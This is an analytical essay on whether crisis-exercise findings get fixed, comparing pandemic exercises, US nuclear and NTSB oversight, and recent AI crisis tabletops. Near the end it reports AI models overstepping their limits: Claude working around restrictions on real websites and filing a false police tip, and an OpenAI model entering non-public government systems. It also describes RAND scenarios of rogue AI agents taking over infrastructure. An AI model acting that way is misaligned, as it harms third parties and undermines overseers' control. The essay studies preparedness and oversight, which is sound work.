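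These studies mostly measure whether people do better on the same or a similar task soon afterwards. A control-room team that has been using the wrong radio channel can agree on the right one during the debrief and use it an hour later. The people who noticed the problem can fix it by changing what they do, without anyone else's permission or money. If the same team reports that police radios cannot reach the fire service, the finding has to go to people who were not in the room, who have other priorities and may control only part of the budget. An excellent discussion in the debrief gives them a clearer description of the problem, but it doesn't give them more reason to act on it.

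The public health review *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* suggests that these reviews can help whole systems as well as teams. They work best when organisers choose incidents for what they can teach, include a broad range of people, allow time for reflection and look for root causes. The paper also calls for a system that rewards learning, and lists liability and politics among the obstacles. Few exercise reports come close to meeting these conditions.

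Exercises can therefore leave participants better prepared even when most of the written findings are not implemented. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, an analysis of health-emergency exercises and reviews from 2016 to 2019, lists a better understanding of roles and more contact between sectors among the benefits. HHS and FEMA may have gained these benefits from Crimson Contagion, although the states' request process still failed. This helps explain why officials who took part in an exercise often call it a success when auditors later find few results. The benefits last only as long as the same people stay in their jobs.

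### What the studies have not measured

The format of the reports may partly explain why the same words recur in them. Savoia and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the relevant reports were organised by "capability", and that about 80% of those followed the same federal list. Evaluators who must fill in a section on information sharing will usually find something to put in it. Reports can also omit real problems. More than 90% of the hurricane reports contained no observations about warning the public, which surely does not mean that the warnings went perfectly. A weakness may therefore disappear from later reports only because it is no longer on the evaluators' list.

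A problem can also seem to recur because standards have risen. A health department might report in one emergency that it could not reach hospitals, and in the next that it had sent them more updates than anyone could track. A researcher would probably file both under information sharing and count a recurrence, although the department had fixed the original fault and created a new one. Overload and redundancy were the most common information-tracking problems that Savoia and colleagues recorded. Researchers need measurements, such as the share of hospitals that received a message within an hour, to distinguish a new fault from an unresolved one.

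Very few studies take a list of findings and follow each one until it is fixed or abandoned. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a study of American laboratories that handle dangerous germs, comes close. It took the recommendations of two federal expert panels and searched regulations, proposed rules, agency websites and news reports for any action on each. It then compared the action with the panels' reasoning to judge whether the government had dealt with the original concern. This is a much stricter test than asking an agency whether it has finished. The method works well for recommendations that end in a published rule, and less well for ones that depend on what laboratory staff do every day.

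Nobody appears to have published a study like this for a large sample of nuclear or pandemic exercise findings. Researchers would have to choose the findings before knowing which had lapsed, and record what each fix would cost, how many agencies it needed and whether it challenged an existing plan. They could then compare the completion rates with what each explanation implies, and use later exercises to check the fixes that agencies reported as complete. The British table on Cygnus has some of this information, but it covers only 22 lessons, and officials graded their own work.

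## Comparison with systems that require findings to be fixed

British officials assessed their own progress in acting on the findings of Exercise Cygnus, and the public did not see the assessments for three years. The operators of American nuclear power plants also assess their own exercises, but a federal inspector watches each exercise, keeps a separate list of weaknesses and compares it with the operator's.

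### Exercise rules at US nuclear power plants

Each US nuclear plant holds an evaluated exercise every two years, with drills in between. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, judges how the operator's staff perform on the site, and FEMA judges the state and local officials who would warn, shelter or evacuate people outside it.

Inspectors have followed the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) since July. It focuses on classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, estimating radiation doses, and recommending what the public should do. Some of the standards are exact. For example, the state and local authorities named in the plan must be told of an emergency within 15 minutes of its declaration.

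Suppose, as an invented example, that a dose-assessment team uses an old wind reading and recommends evacuating the wrong area. The rules then work as follows:

1. The operator's staff discuss the exercise and draw up a list of weaknesses, which senior managers review. Inspectors may watch but must keep the weaknesses they saw to themselves until the managers have finished.
2. The inspectors compare the two lists. If the operator caught the mistake, it goes into the plant's corrective action programme, and the NRC does not count it against the plant. If the operator missed it, the inspectors record the omission as a failure to comply with the regulations and assess how serious it is.
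3. The operator must correct the weakness. NRC regulations require this for every weakness that a critique identifies, whether in an exercise, a drill or training.
4. Before the next evaluated exercise, inspectors read the list of earlier weaknesses and then watch for them. If the wind mistake recurs, they go through its complete history, including whether the operator finished the corrective actions.

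The instructions for the last step sensibly don't treat a single result as proof of whether a correction worked. A problem may recur once despite an effective correction, and a single success may come from "one well-drilled team". The NRC may require another exercise if staff perform so badly that it can't tell whether they still have the key skills.

For the off-site response, FEMA must brief the participants within 48 hours and promptly tell state officials in writing about any deficiencies. The state then has to amend its plan or take other measures, such as a remedial exercise, to show FEMA's regional administrator that it has corrected them. FEMA grades an off-site finding as Level 1 if it is serious enough to cast doubt on whether officials could protect the public, and as Level 2 otherwise.

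The operator's licence depends on both its own emergency preparedness and that of the surrounding states and localities. If the NRC finds that serious deficiencies leave the public without adequate protection, the licence conditions allow four months to correct them. If they are not corrected by then, the commission must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action. The agreement between the NRC and FEMA mentions violations, civil penalties, orders and shutdown as possible enforcement, and commits the NRC to working with operators to help states and localities correct deficiencies found in exercises.

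This arrangement gives a power company good reason to help fix weaknesses it shares with a county, by providing training, equipment or staff time. The company can't give orders to the county sheriff, but it could lose a great deal of money if the county's evacuation plan fails. In the British and American pandemic exercises, no participant stood to lose anything comparable from another body's failure.

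The system also avoids the overload the Pentagon feared when it kept most exercise problems out of its remedial action program. Each operator tracks all its own weaknesses, and federal inspectors read the lists and concentrate on the most important tasks. The NRC budgets only 80 to 85 hours to inspect an exercise, about two working weeks for one person.

The rules require weaknesses to be corrected, but neither agency appears to publish an overall figure for how many exercise weaknesses operators and states actually correct, or how fast, so there is no rate to compare with the 8 out of 22 for Cygnus. Plants probably close more of their findings than health ministries do, because an unresolved finding can have serious consequences for them.

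The rules may also change soon. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that officials expected to meet the deadline of 23 November. One proposal would let every type of reactor use "performance-based" emergency planning, in which an operator shows that it can achieve certain results but has more freedom in choosing how. This could make exercises more important, since they are one of the main ways to show this.

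### The Energy Department's nuclear sites

The US Department of Energy owns the sites where the country builds nuclear weapons and stores much of the waste. Contractors run most of them, and the department, not the NRC, sets and enforces their emergency rules. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee these sites from outside the department. The Board can inspect them, hold hearings and send formal recommendations to the secretary of energy, who must reply publicly and produce a plan for carrying out any the secretary accepts. The Board can't fine anyone or close a facility.

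In February 2014, a truck caught fire at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground waste store in New Mexico, and radioactive material escaped there nine days later. That September, the Board issued Recommendation 2014-1, on emergency preparedness at all the department's defence nuclear sites. According to the Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, the Board wanted competent staff, exercises that challenged existing capabilities, and a continuous effort to find deficiencies, with improvements in place by 2016.

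The department accepted the recommendation in November but told the Board that it would need more than the one year normally allowed for implementation (Jacobson and Fletcher, 2014, *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer*). Its plan followed in April 2015.

That October, the deputy secretary took a useful step by telling the department's main divisions to report their open emergency findings to a single office. Deborah Wilber, who led that office, passed the instruction on to the Board. In July 2016 she sent the Board the resulting list, which few of the organisations in this history could have produced. The Exchange Monitor (2016) counted dozens of findings across several sites. Some sites had already resolved theirs, some reported that there had been no deficiency, and others gave a planned completion date.

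In February 2016 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board complained that the plan did not explain how the department would identify recurring problems, find their common causes and correct them. A year later the Board's chairman called the plan "inadequate and significantly behind schedule", according to the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. The Board's *Emergency Preparedness and Response at the Pantex Plant* (2015), another recommendation but about a single site, called for timely correction of specific deficiencies at the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons.

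The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board closed Recommendation 2014-1 on 13 December 2017 (Department of Energy, *Recommendation 2014-1, Emergency Preparedness and Response*), but it was not satisfied. In *Regarding Closed Board Recommendation 2014-1*, the Board objected that the department had given nearly all the work to its Office of Emergency Operations, which had no authority to make the sites carry it out. The Joint Deployment Agency, created after Nifty Nugget, had the same weakness. The Board also saw no sign that the department had used the list of deficiencies to tell senior leaders where they were vulnerable, and concluded that the list "did not serve its intended purpose".

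The Energy Department's weapons sites are the closest available comparison with the power plants, because the hazards and many of the emergency tasks are similar. They also held exercises and recorded what went wrong, but no outside body could require them to fix it. The comparison is imperfect because weapons sites vary much more than power reactors, and most of the evidence comes from the Board, whose job is to criticise.

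### The transportation board's closure rate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents rather than exercises, cannot compel anyone to carry out its recommendations either. Yet recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB publishes the status of every recommendation it has made since 1967.

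The NTSB uses "closed" more broadly than "done". According to its *Status Explanation*, the NTSB closes a recommendation when the recipient has done what it asked, done more, or found an acceptable alternative. It also closes a recommendation when the recipient refuses and further argument seems pointless, when the recipient never replies, when events have made the action irrelevant, or when a newer recommendation replaces it. The label shows which of these happened, so a reader can tell a refusal from a fix. The British table on Cygnus had no category for refusal.

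A seaplane crash in September 2022 shows how a finding moves through the system. The aircraft, a DHC-3 Otter, dived into the water near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that controls the angle of the tail. Without it, a nut had unscrewed in flight and the pilot could no longer control the aircraft's pitch. In response to an NTSB recommendation, the manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual so that mechanics must fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism. The NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* describes several years as the usual time.

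The NTSB could check the new manual, but unlike a nuclear plant inspector, it had no later evaluated exercise where it could watch whether people followed the manual.

The 82% also leaves out everything still open, including recommendations that the recipient is resisting. The figures for 2025 show how much this matters for the federal agencies that regulate transport:

| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Still open, unacceptable response |
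|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Other transport agencies and the Coast Guard | 17 | 1 | 37 |

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had 38 open recommendations to which the NTSB considered its response unacceptable, even though its record on closures that year was perfect. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's finding that the agency had acted on five of 81 recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that over 25 years nearly a quarter of the recommendations to the FAA had ended in an unacceptable action or been replaced after a later crash.

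The headline acceptance rate also changes little from year to year. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts it between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008. The rate seems to cover all closures to date, so a single year has little effect. If all 125 recommendations closed in 2025 had been closed as unacceptable, a rate of 82% would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

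Even with these reservations, this record is much better than any known for pandemic exercises, partly because of how the NTSB writes and pursues its recommendations. Its staff try to make each one measurable and address it to the organisation best able to act. In 2025 they analysed 132 responses, held 62 meetings with recipients and followed up 138 times by email or phone.

Accidents also create pressure that exercises don't. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The final report's 50 recommendations have been harder to settle. Six months after the report came out, NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy complained publicly about the open recommendations and insisted that recipients must implement all 50 to prevent another such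 collision (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

### South Korea's exercise of December 2019

South Korean laboratory staff had no regulator threatening them and only about a month between their exercise and the real emergency. On 17 December 2019, two dozen infectious disease specialists worked through a scenario in which a South Korean family catches pneumonia on a trip to China and infects colleagues and medical workers. The Japan Times (2020) reported that the team developed a procedure for finding the pathogen and its origin. One of the experts said the exercise led directly to tools the country used less than a month later.

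The scenario was less of a coincidence than it sounds, because a laboratory task force had been preparing an exercise about a new coronavirus since September 2018, with MERS in mind. The country's disease control agency had set up the task force that year for outbreaks of unknown diseases. The task force sorted such diseases into five groups by symptoms and prepared a sequence of tests for each. Staff first test a sample for the known causes of, say, severe respiratory illness. If they rule all of those out, they read the genetic material in the sample to look for something new.

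The exercise therefore contributed to a project that already had staff and an owner. The people who would use the procedure were in the room and could improve it without waiting for a report or asking another department. The same conditions make debriefs effective for small teams.

Other preparations dated from the overhaul after the 2015 MERS outbreak. The Japan Times (2022) credits this overhaul with giving South Korea a global edge, and describes the December session as one of a quarterly series. On 3 January 2020, 17 days before the first confirmed case, the government raised its alert level and introduced special checks on arrivals from Wuhan, according to the Imperial College COVID-19 response team (2020). On 27 January officials met representatives of more than 20 medical companies at Seoul's main railway station, a meeting that Hwang (2020) includes among the ten decisive scenes of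 the country's epidemic. About a week later, the government cleared the first commercial test kit through an emergency approval route created after MERS.

The exercise's contribution is easy to overstate. Chinese scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence on 12 January, which allowed laboratories in many countries to design a test. Being ready to identify an unknown virus probably saved South Korea days or weeks. Large-scale testing depended on the companies, the approval route and the laboratory network, which took years to arrange after a real outbreak. The claim of a direct link also comes from someone who took part in the exercise.

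### Are nuclear plant findings simply easier to fix?

Much of what inspectors look for at a power plant is narrow. A control-room team can practise notifying a county within 15 minutes until it succeeds, which mostly takes staff time. A pandemic exercise may find a need for 10,000 more care-home places, which practice cannot supply. A fair comparison would match plant findings with pandemic findings of similar size, such as those about a supply request form or a schedule of conference calls.

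Nuclear plants still seem to have an advantage when only cheap, simple fixes are compared. Such fixes often went undone after Crimson Contagion and Cygnus, and Energy Department sites also had many narrow findings. At the plants, unlike in these other cases, an inspector returns on a known date with the list of earlier findings.

The penalties are harder to copy. A shutdown costs a power company money every day, but no regulator could suspend a health ministry's work during a pandemic. A fine on the ministry would move public money between accounts and might leave less for the stockpile. The NTSB's figures suggest that government bodies are less likely to act on recommendations even when nobody faces a fine. In 2025, 36 of the 43 recommendations closed for transport agencies and the Coast Guard had an acceptable outcome (84%), compared with 77 of 82 for all other recipients (94%). These numbers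 are small and exclude the 197 recommendations that the agencies were still resisting. Companies may also act for reasons that do not apply to a ministry, such as lawsuits and insurance.

### Whether strict grading makes exercises easier

An operator that could lose its licence for performing badly in an exercise has a reason to make the exercise easy. It could reuse a scenario that staff have recently practised, or a controller, who feeds information to the players, could give them hints. The results would look excellent even though the weaknesses remained.

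NRC inspectors guard against this possibility by reviewing the scenario beforehand and watching for hints during play. They may treat a hint that hides a weakness as a failure to comply. They can also discuss a remedial exercise with their managers if the same staff have already practised much of the scenario, or if the scenario gives staff no chance to show key skills. Inspectors also have instructions not to hover near where players are about to make a decision, because this could give away the next event.

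Predictable scenarios were a concern long before the current instructions. When the NRC (2011) revised its emergency rules, partly because of security issues identified after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its supporting document included a section headed "Challenging Drills and Exercises". Since then operators have had to vary their scenarios over an eight-year cycle, including attacks on the plant and accidents that release little or no radiation, so staff can no longer assume that every exercise will build up slowly to a large release.

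A more basic protection is that an operator gains little by hiding a mistake, because poor performance is not a violation if the operator identifies and corrects it, while failing to notice it may be. By contrast, the emergency managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study complained about exercises that people avoided for fear of embarrassment.

Some of the incentive remains. The NRC also tracks how often staff classify emergencies, notify the authorities and recommend protective action correctly and on time, and exercises count towards this performance indicator. In an older NRC guide, a complete failure in one of those tasks rates "yellow", while a complete failure of the system for holding exercises and learning from them rates "white", one step less serious. An operator might reasonably conclude that performing well in an exercise matters more than critiquing it honestly.

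It is unknown whether exercises have become easier. High scores could result from skilled staff or easy scenarios, and only a comparison of scenarios over many years could show which. Real emergencies provide little evidence, because the country's only severe accident at a commercial power reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened before most of these rules existed.

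## AI crisis exercises and what happens to their findings

Governments, companies and think tanks have rehearsed AI emergencies since at least 2024. Some exercises covered people misusing AI, for example to attack computer networks, and others covered loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately restrain an AI system that acts by itself. Unlike American nuclear plants, AI companies have no inspector who returns with a list of the mistakes their staff made in the last exercise. Most of the AI exercises are recent, so their findings have had much less time to lapse than those from Cygnus, but it is already possible to check which findings have an owner, a deadline or a retest.

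### CISA's tabletops and the playbook

In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, held two AI tabletop exercises with companies, federal agencies and foreign partners. Microsoft and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the exercises. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the main aims were to explore how companies and government would share information about a cyber incident involving an AI system, and to find weaknesses in their response plans.

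CISA put the lessons into its AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. It had already tested a draft at the second exercise with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. The agency wrote and tested a remedy within a year, which is faster than almost anything in the Cygnus record. But this was an easy case, because the remedy was a procedure that CISA could write without anyone's permission and that companies can choose whether to follow.

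CISA has published the scenarios but apparently no after-action report, so outsiders can't tell which weaknesses the players found or whether the playbook deals with all of them. In its January 2025 announcement, CISA promised to update the playbook regularly but gave no dates. Nearly two years later, it does not appear to have published a second edition, although AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are now far more capable and more widely used.

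### RAND's exercises

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, runs the largest known series of AI crisis exercises, called "Day After AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a contested term that often means AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Girven, one of the RAND researchers involved, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per exercise, that is about 700 participants, or fewer if some people played more than once.

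*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise, which began in spring 2025. The players acted as the president's most senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, analysts trace the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories.

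The players' choices depended mostly on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter China around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, and it would be hard to do both. All four groups also wanted to switch off only the riskiest machines, but doubted that the government could do it. The government would need help from the companies that made the machines, some of them foreign. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephones and networks they planned to use to coordinate the response.

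These findings differ from those of Cygnus, where officials tried out real plans and discovered that the plans didn't fit together. RAND's players had no plan to test, and the notetakers mainly recorded what the players wished they had. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and one run included only one current or former official. The reports are useful for working out what a plan should contain, but weaker evidence of how a real government would perform.

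Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that would help, but do not assign owners or deadlines to them. RAND started the project itself and paid for it from its own income and donations, so no department had commissioned the work or had to respond to its findings.

RAND intends to run the scenario again, and may give the next players a capability that earlier players asked for, such as quick identification of an attacker. Most exercise programmes retest after someone has paid for the fix. RAND's reruns could show whether a fix is worth paying for, which is valuable when the fix is expensive. They can't show whether an agency could build it, because the facilitator decides how well a simulated tool works.

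RAND has published similar reports on other scenarios, including *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that starts when someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Health agencies would want that for a natural pandemic too, so they are the obvious bodies to act on this finding, and there is a case for funding it that does not depend on predictions about AI.

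Other think tanks also run exercises. The scenario in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* starts with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, then adds signs of foreign interference.

### Exercises with serving officials

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises for senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks.

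The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, using time they could have spent responding. They had no trustworthy way to judge the model's risks independently, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting a failure of their own. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer, but none over people who already had the new model.

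A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had reported that there was no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Both groups identified the same kind of gap, but the 2025 work was a research report on a different danger, so the similarity does not prove that anyone ignored a finding. A threshold takes little work to write but is harder to agree on, because the department that declares a crisis will usually have to lead the response and explain the disruption.

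The US Army's exercise was instead meant to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). It brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon for half a day on 27 April 2026. Because the exercise was designed to promote AI agents, it is unlikely to be the best way to discover what happens when they fail.

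The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes an exercise at JATEC, a joint NATO and Ukrainian training centre in Poland (FDD, 2026). Teams, some working remotely from their home countries, faced simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks. One observer thought their coordination fell short of what a real crisis would require, and said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". This criticism could also apply to the American agencies in the Nifty Nugget exercise half a century earlier.

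| Exercise | Public record | Owner and deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Scenarios and playbook | CISA owns the playbook; no deadline for updates | Second exercise tested a draft |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency, 2025 | Full report | Neither | RAND plans reruns |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | Report, April 2026 | Neither in the summary | None in the summary |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France | Report, July 2026 | Neither in the summary | None in the summary |
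| US Army, April 2026 | News release | Neither public | None public |
| JATEC | Think tank's account | Neither public | None public |

Governments may have assigned some of these findings privately. Intelligence agencies and defence ministries have presumably held exercises that they haven't announced at all.

### What companies promise

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to having an internal advisory group call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. The revised framework of April 2025 does not appear to contain this commitment.

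OpenAI still seems to hold something like tabletop exercises. A spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", but the company has not published any findings from them. Dropping the promise may therefore have changed little inside OpenAI. But a promise gives outsiders grounds to ask why a company missed a drill, which they lack when the drills are voluntary and private.

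Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to run exercises for incidents such as the theft of a model or a serious failure of its safeguards. It did not say how often it would run them or promise to publish the results, and it has since revised the policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focuses on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require, and does not appear to promise exercises. Somani and colleagues had recommended that all developers hold regular exercises to test their procedures for escalating problems.

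Some of the companies' current planning is about politics. Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through how the public and Congress would react to a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Anthropic declined to comment. Such planning could prepare a company for a hearing without making it better at stopping the attack, though the same companies may be rehearsing the technical response separately.

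### What the laws require

Legislators have begun to address loss of control over AI in law. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a bill in the US Senate among the texts that address it. SB 53, the EU code and New York's RAISE Act all require reports of real incidents, but none of the three appears to require developers to hold crisis exercises.

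SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an authority. The RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours. The European code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its deadlines for a first report depend on the harm, and the shortest is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the three requires an exercise, and the closest any comes is the code's request that developers have their security tested.

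California's law could make a developer's promise to run drills enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they would respond to incidents, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if they don't follow it. A company that wrote an annual drill into its framework would have to hold it, which also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the drill out.

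A duty to report incidents is useful, but it applies only after something has gone wrong. If staff discover in a drill that nobody on the night shift has the authority to take a model offline, the company does not have to tell anyone.

### One finding traced: a back channel to China

Players in all four Robot Insurgency exercises said the United States would need to cooperate with China against a rogue AI. They suggested setting up a back channel in advance so that officials in both countries would be familiar with the danger and could coordinate a response. This finding has had the most visible follow-up of any published from an AI exercise, which makes it a good case for tracing the steps from finding to implementation.

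The first two steps went well. Players noticed the gap in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues recorded it that October. Acceptance came in September 2026. On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By the end of that week, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel, according to Xinhua (2026, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*).

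There is no public evidence that RAND's exercises influenced the agreement. Hotlines are a familiar idea from the Cold War, and Bessent may never have read the report. The agreement also covers less than the players wanted, since a channel for alerts may not be suited to planning a joint response.

The public record ends before the next step, assignment. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still described the channel as something a new dialogue would create. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after an alert.

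Three US departments could take responsibility for it. The Treasury negotiated the agreement. The State Department already runs a round-the-clock centre that exchanges arms control notifications with other governments. The Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, leads on AI incident response under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the technical staff to judge whether an incident is serious. But *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), an official slide deck from May 2026, ten months after the plan, is subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space", which suggests that the work was still at an early stage. There is an obvious risk that each department will leave the responsibility to the others, as happened with the shipping-channel bridges in the 1980s.

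Defining an incident should be harder than funding the channel. The channel needs duty officers, interpreters and a secure link, which a department could probably pay for out of its existing budget. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the channel was for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government said "AI incidents". This may be only a difference in vocabulary, but it could become a disagreement about whether a bank robbery with an ordinary chatbot counts.

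Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure in the other for an attack. RAND's players faced this problem in their first turn, when they considered military options against China for something AI agents had done on their own.

An American official also can't warn Beijing about an incident that no company has reported to Washington. Companies will worry that an alert would reveal their newest model's weaknesses to a foreign competitor, and intelligence agencies will have similar worries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by EconoTimes, suggested that the two countries start by exchanging limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Alerts would need similar limits but must still give the duty officers enough information to act on.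 The public needs to know only that the channel exists and that someone has tested it.

As of early December, neither the US nor China appears to have announced a test. The simplest would be a routine message, like those that operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline sent each other every hour. That would show that the equipment works and that somebody is at the desk. A joint tabletop exercise would better test whether a senior official on the other side would respond. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his US counterpart, although the line was working. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

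### Fast fixes and findings that expire

AI companies can act much faster than governments on weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could do without a new law, a budget or another organisation's agreement.

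The company acted in response to real incidents, though, not an exercise, and it had been slow to notice at least one of them. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An exercise could have tested both steps. An evaluator could have planted a harmless record of a model doing something it shouldn't, then timed how long staff took to find it and call the right person.

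Suspending access is also a temporary fix. It keeps the models away from real websites during tests but does not change how they behave, and it probably makes the tests less realistic. If Anthropic restores access, it will need to retest the models to see whether the problem is gone. A company can reverse a quick fix as easily as it made it, and no regulator appears to be responsible for checking.

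One company's fix does not protect the others. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. Two companies had similar incidents within about two months, which suggests a weakness shared across the industry. Like state governments after hurricanes, each company can learn from its own failure while its competitors learn only after they fail too.

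Other obstacles from pandemic exercises are likely to be worse for AI. Government departments ultimately answer to the same superior, but a government and a private company don't. Smith and colleagues' players noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, and that officials would depend on network owners for information about what a rogue AI was doing. Shamir and colleagues' players thought governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. A licence condition like those at nuclear plants would be stronger, but it wouldn't affect open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

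Attention is also likely to shift away from a drill's findings faster than it did after Cygnus. A company's safety staff may have to evaluate a new model every few months, each with a release date that matters to customers and investors. They will rarely have such a deadline for acting on a drill finding about an earlier model.

Sometimes dropping such a finding is the right decision. If players discover that a particular model ignores a particular instruction, the company may replace the model before anyone finishes the fix. Conversely, a fix that worked on the old model may fail on its successor. Smith and colleagues told their players to assume that technology and geopolitics would stay much as they were. They set the opening attack in late 2025 or early 2026 and published the results in October 2025, so the scenario's date had nearly arrived before most readers could act on the findings.

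Findings about people and institutions last longer. A government that doesn't know who can declare an AI emergency, or a water company that can't run its pumps by hand, will have the same problem whichever model causes the crisis. Most of what RAND's players asked for addressed problems of this kind, as did the European officials' thresholds. No AI company can fix these problems alone in a few days.
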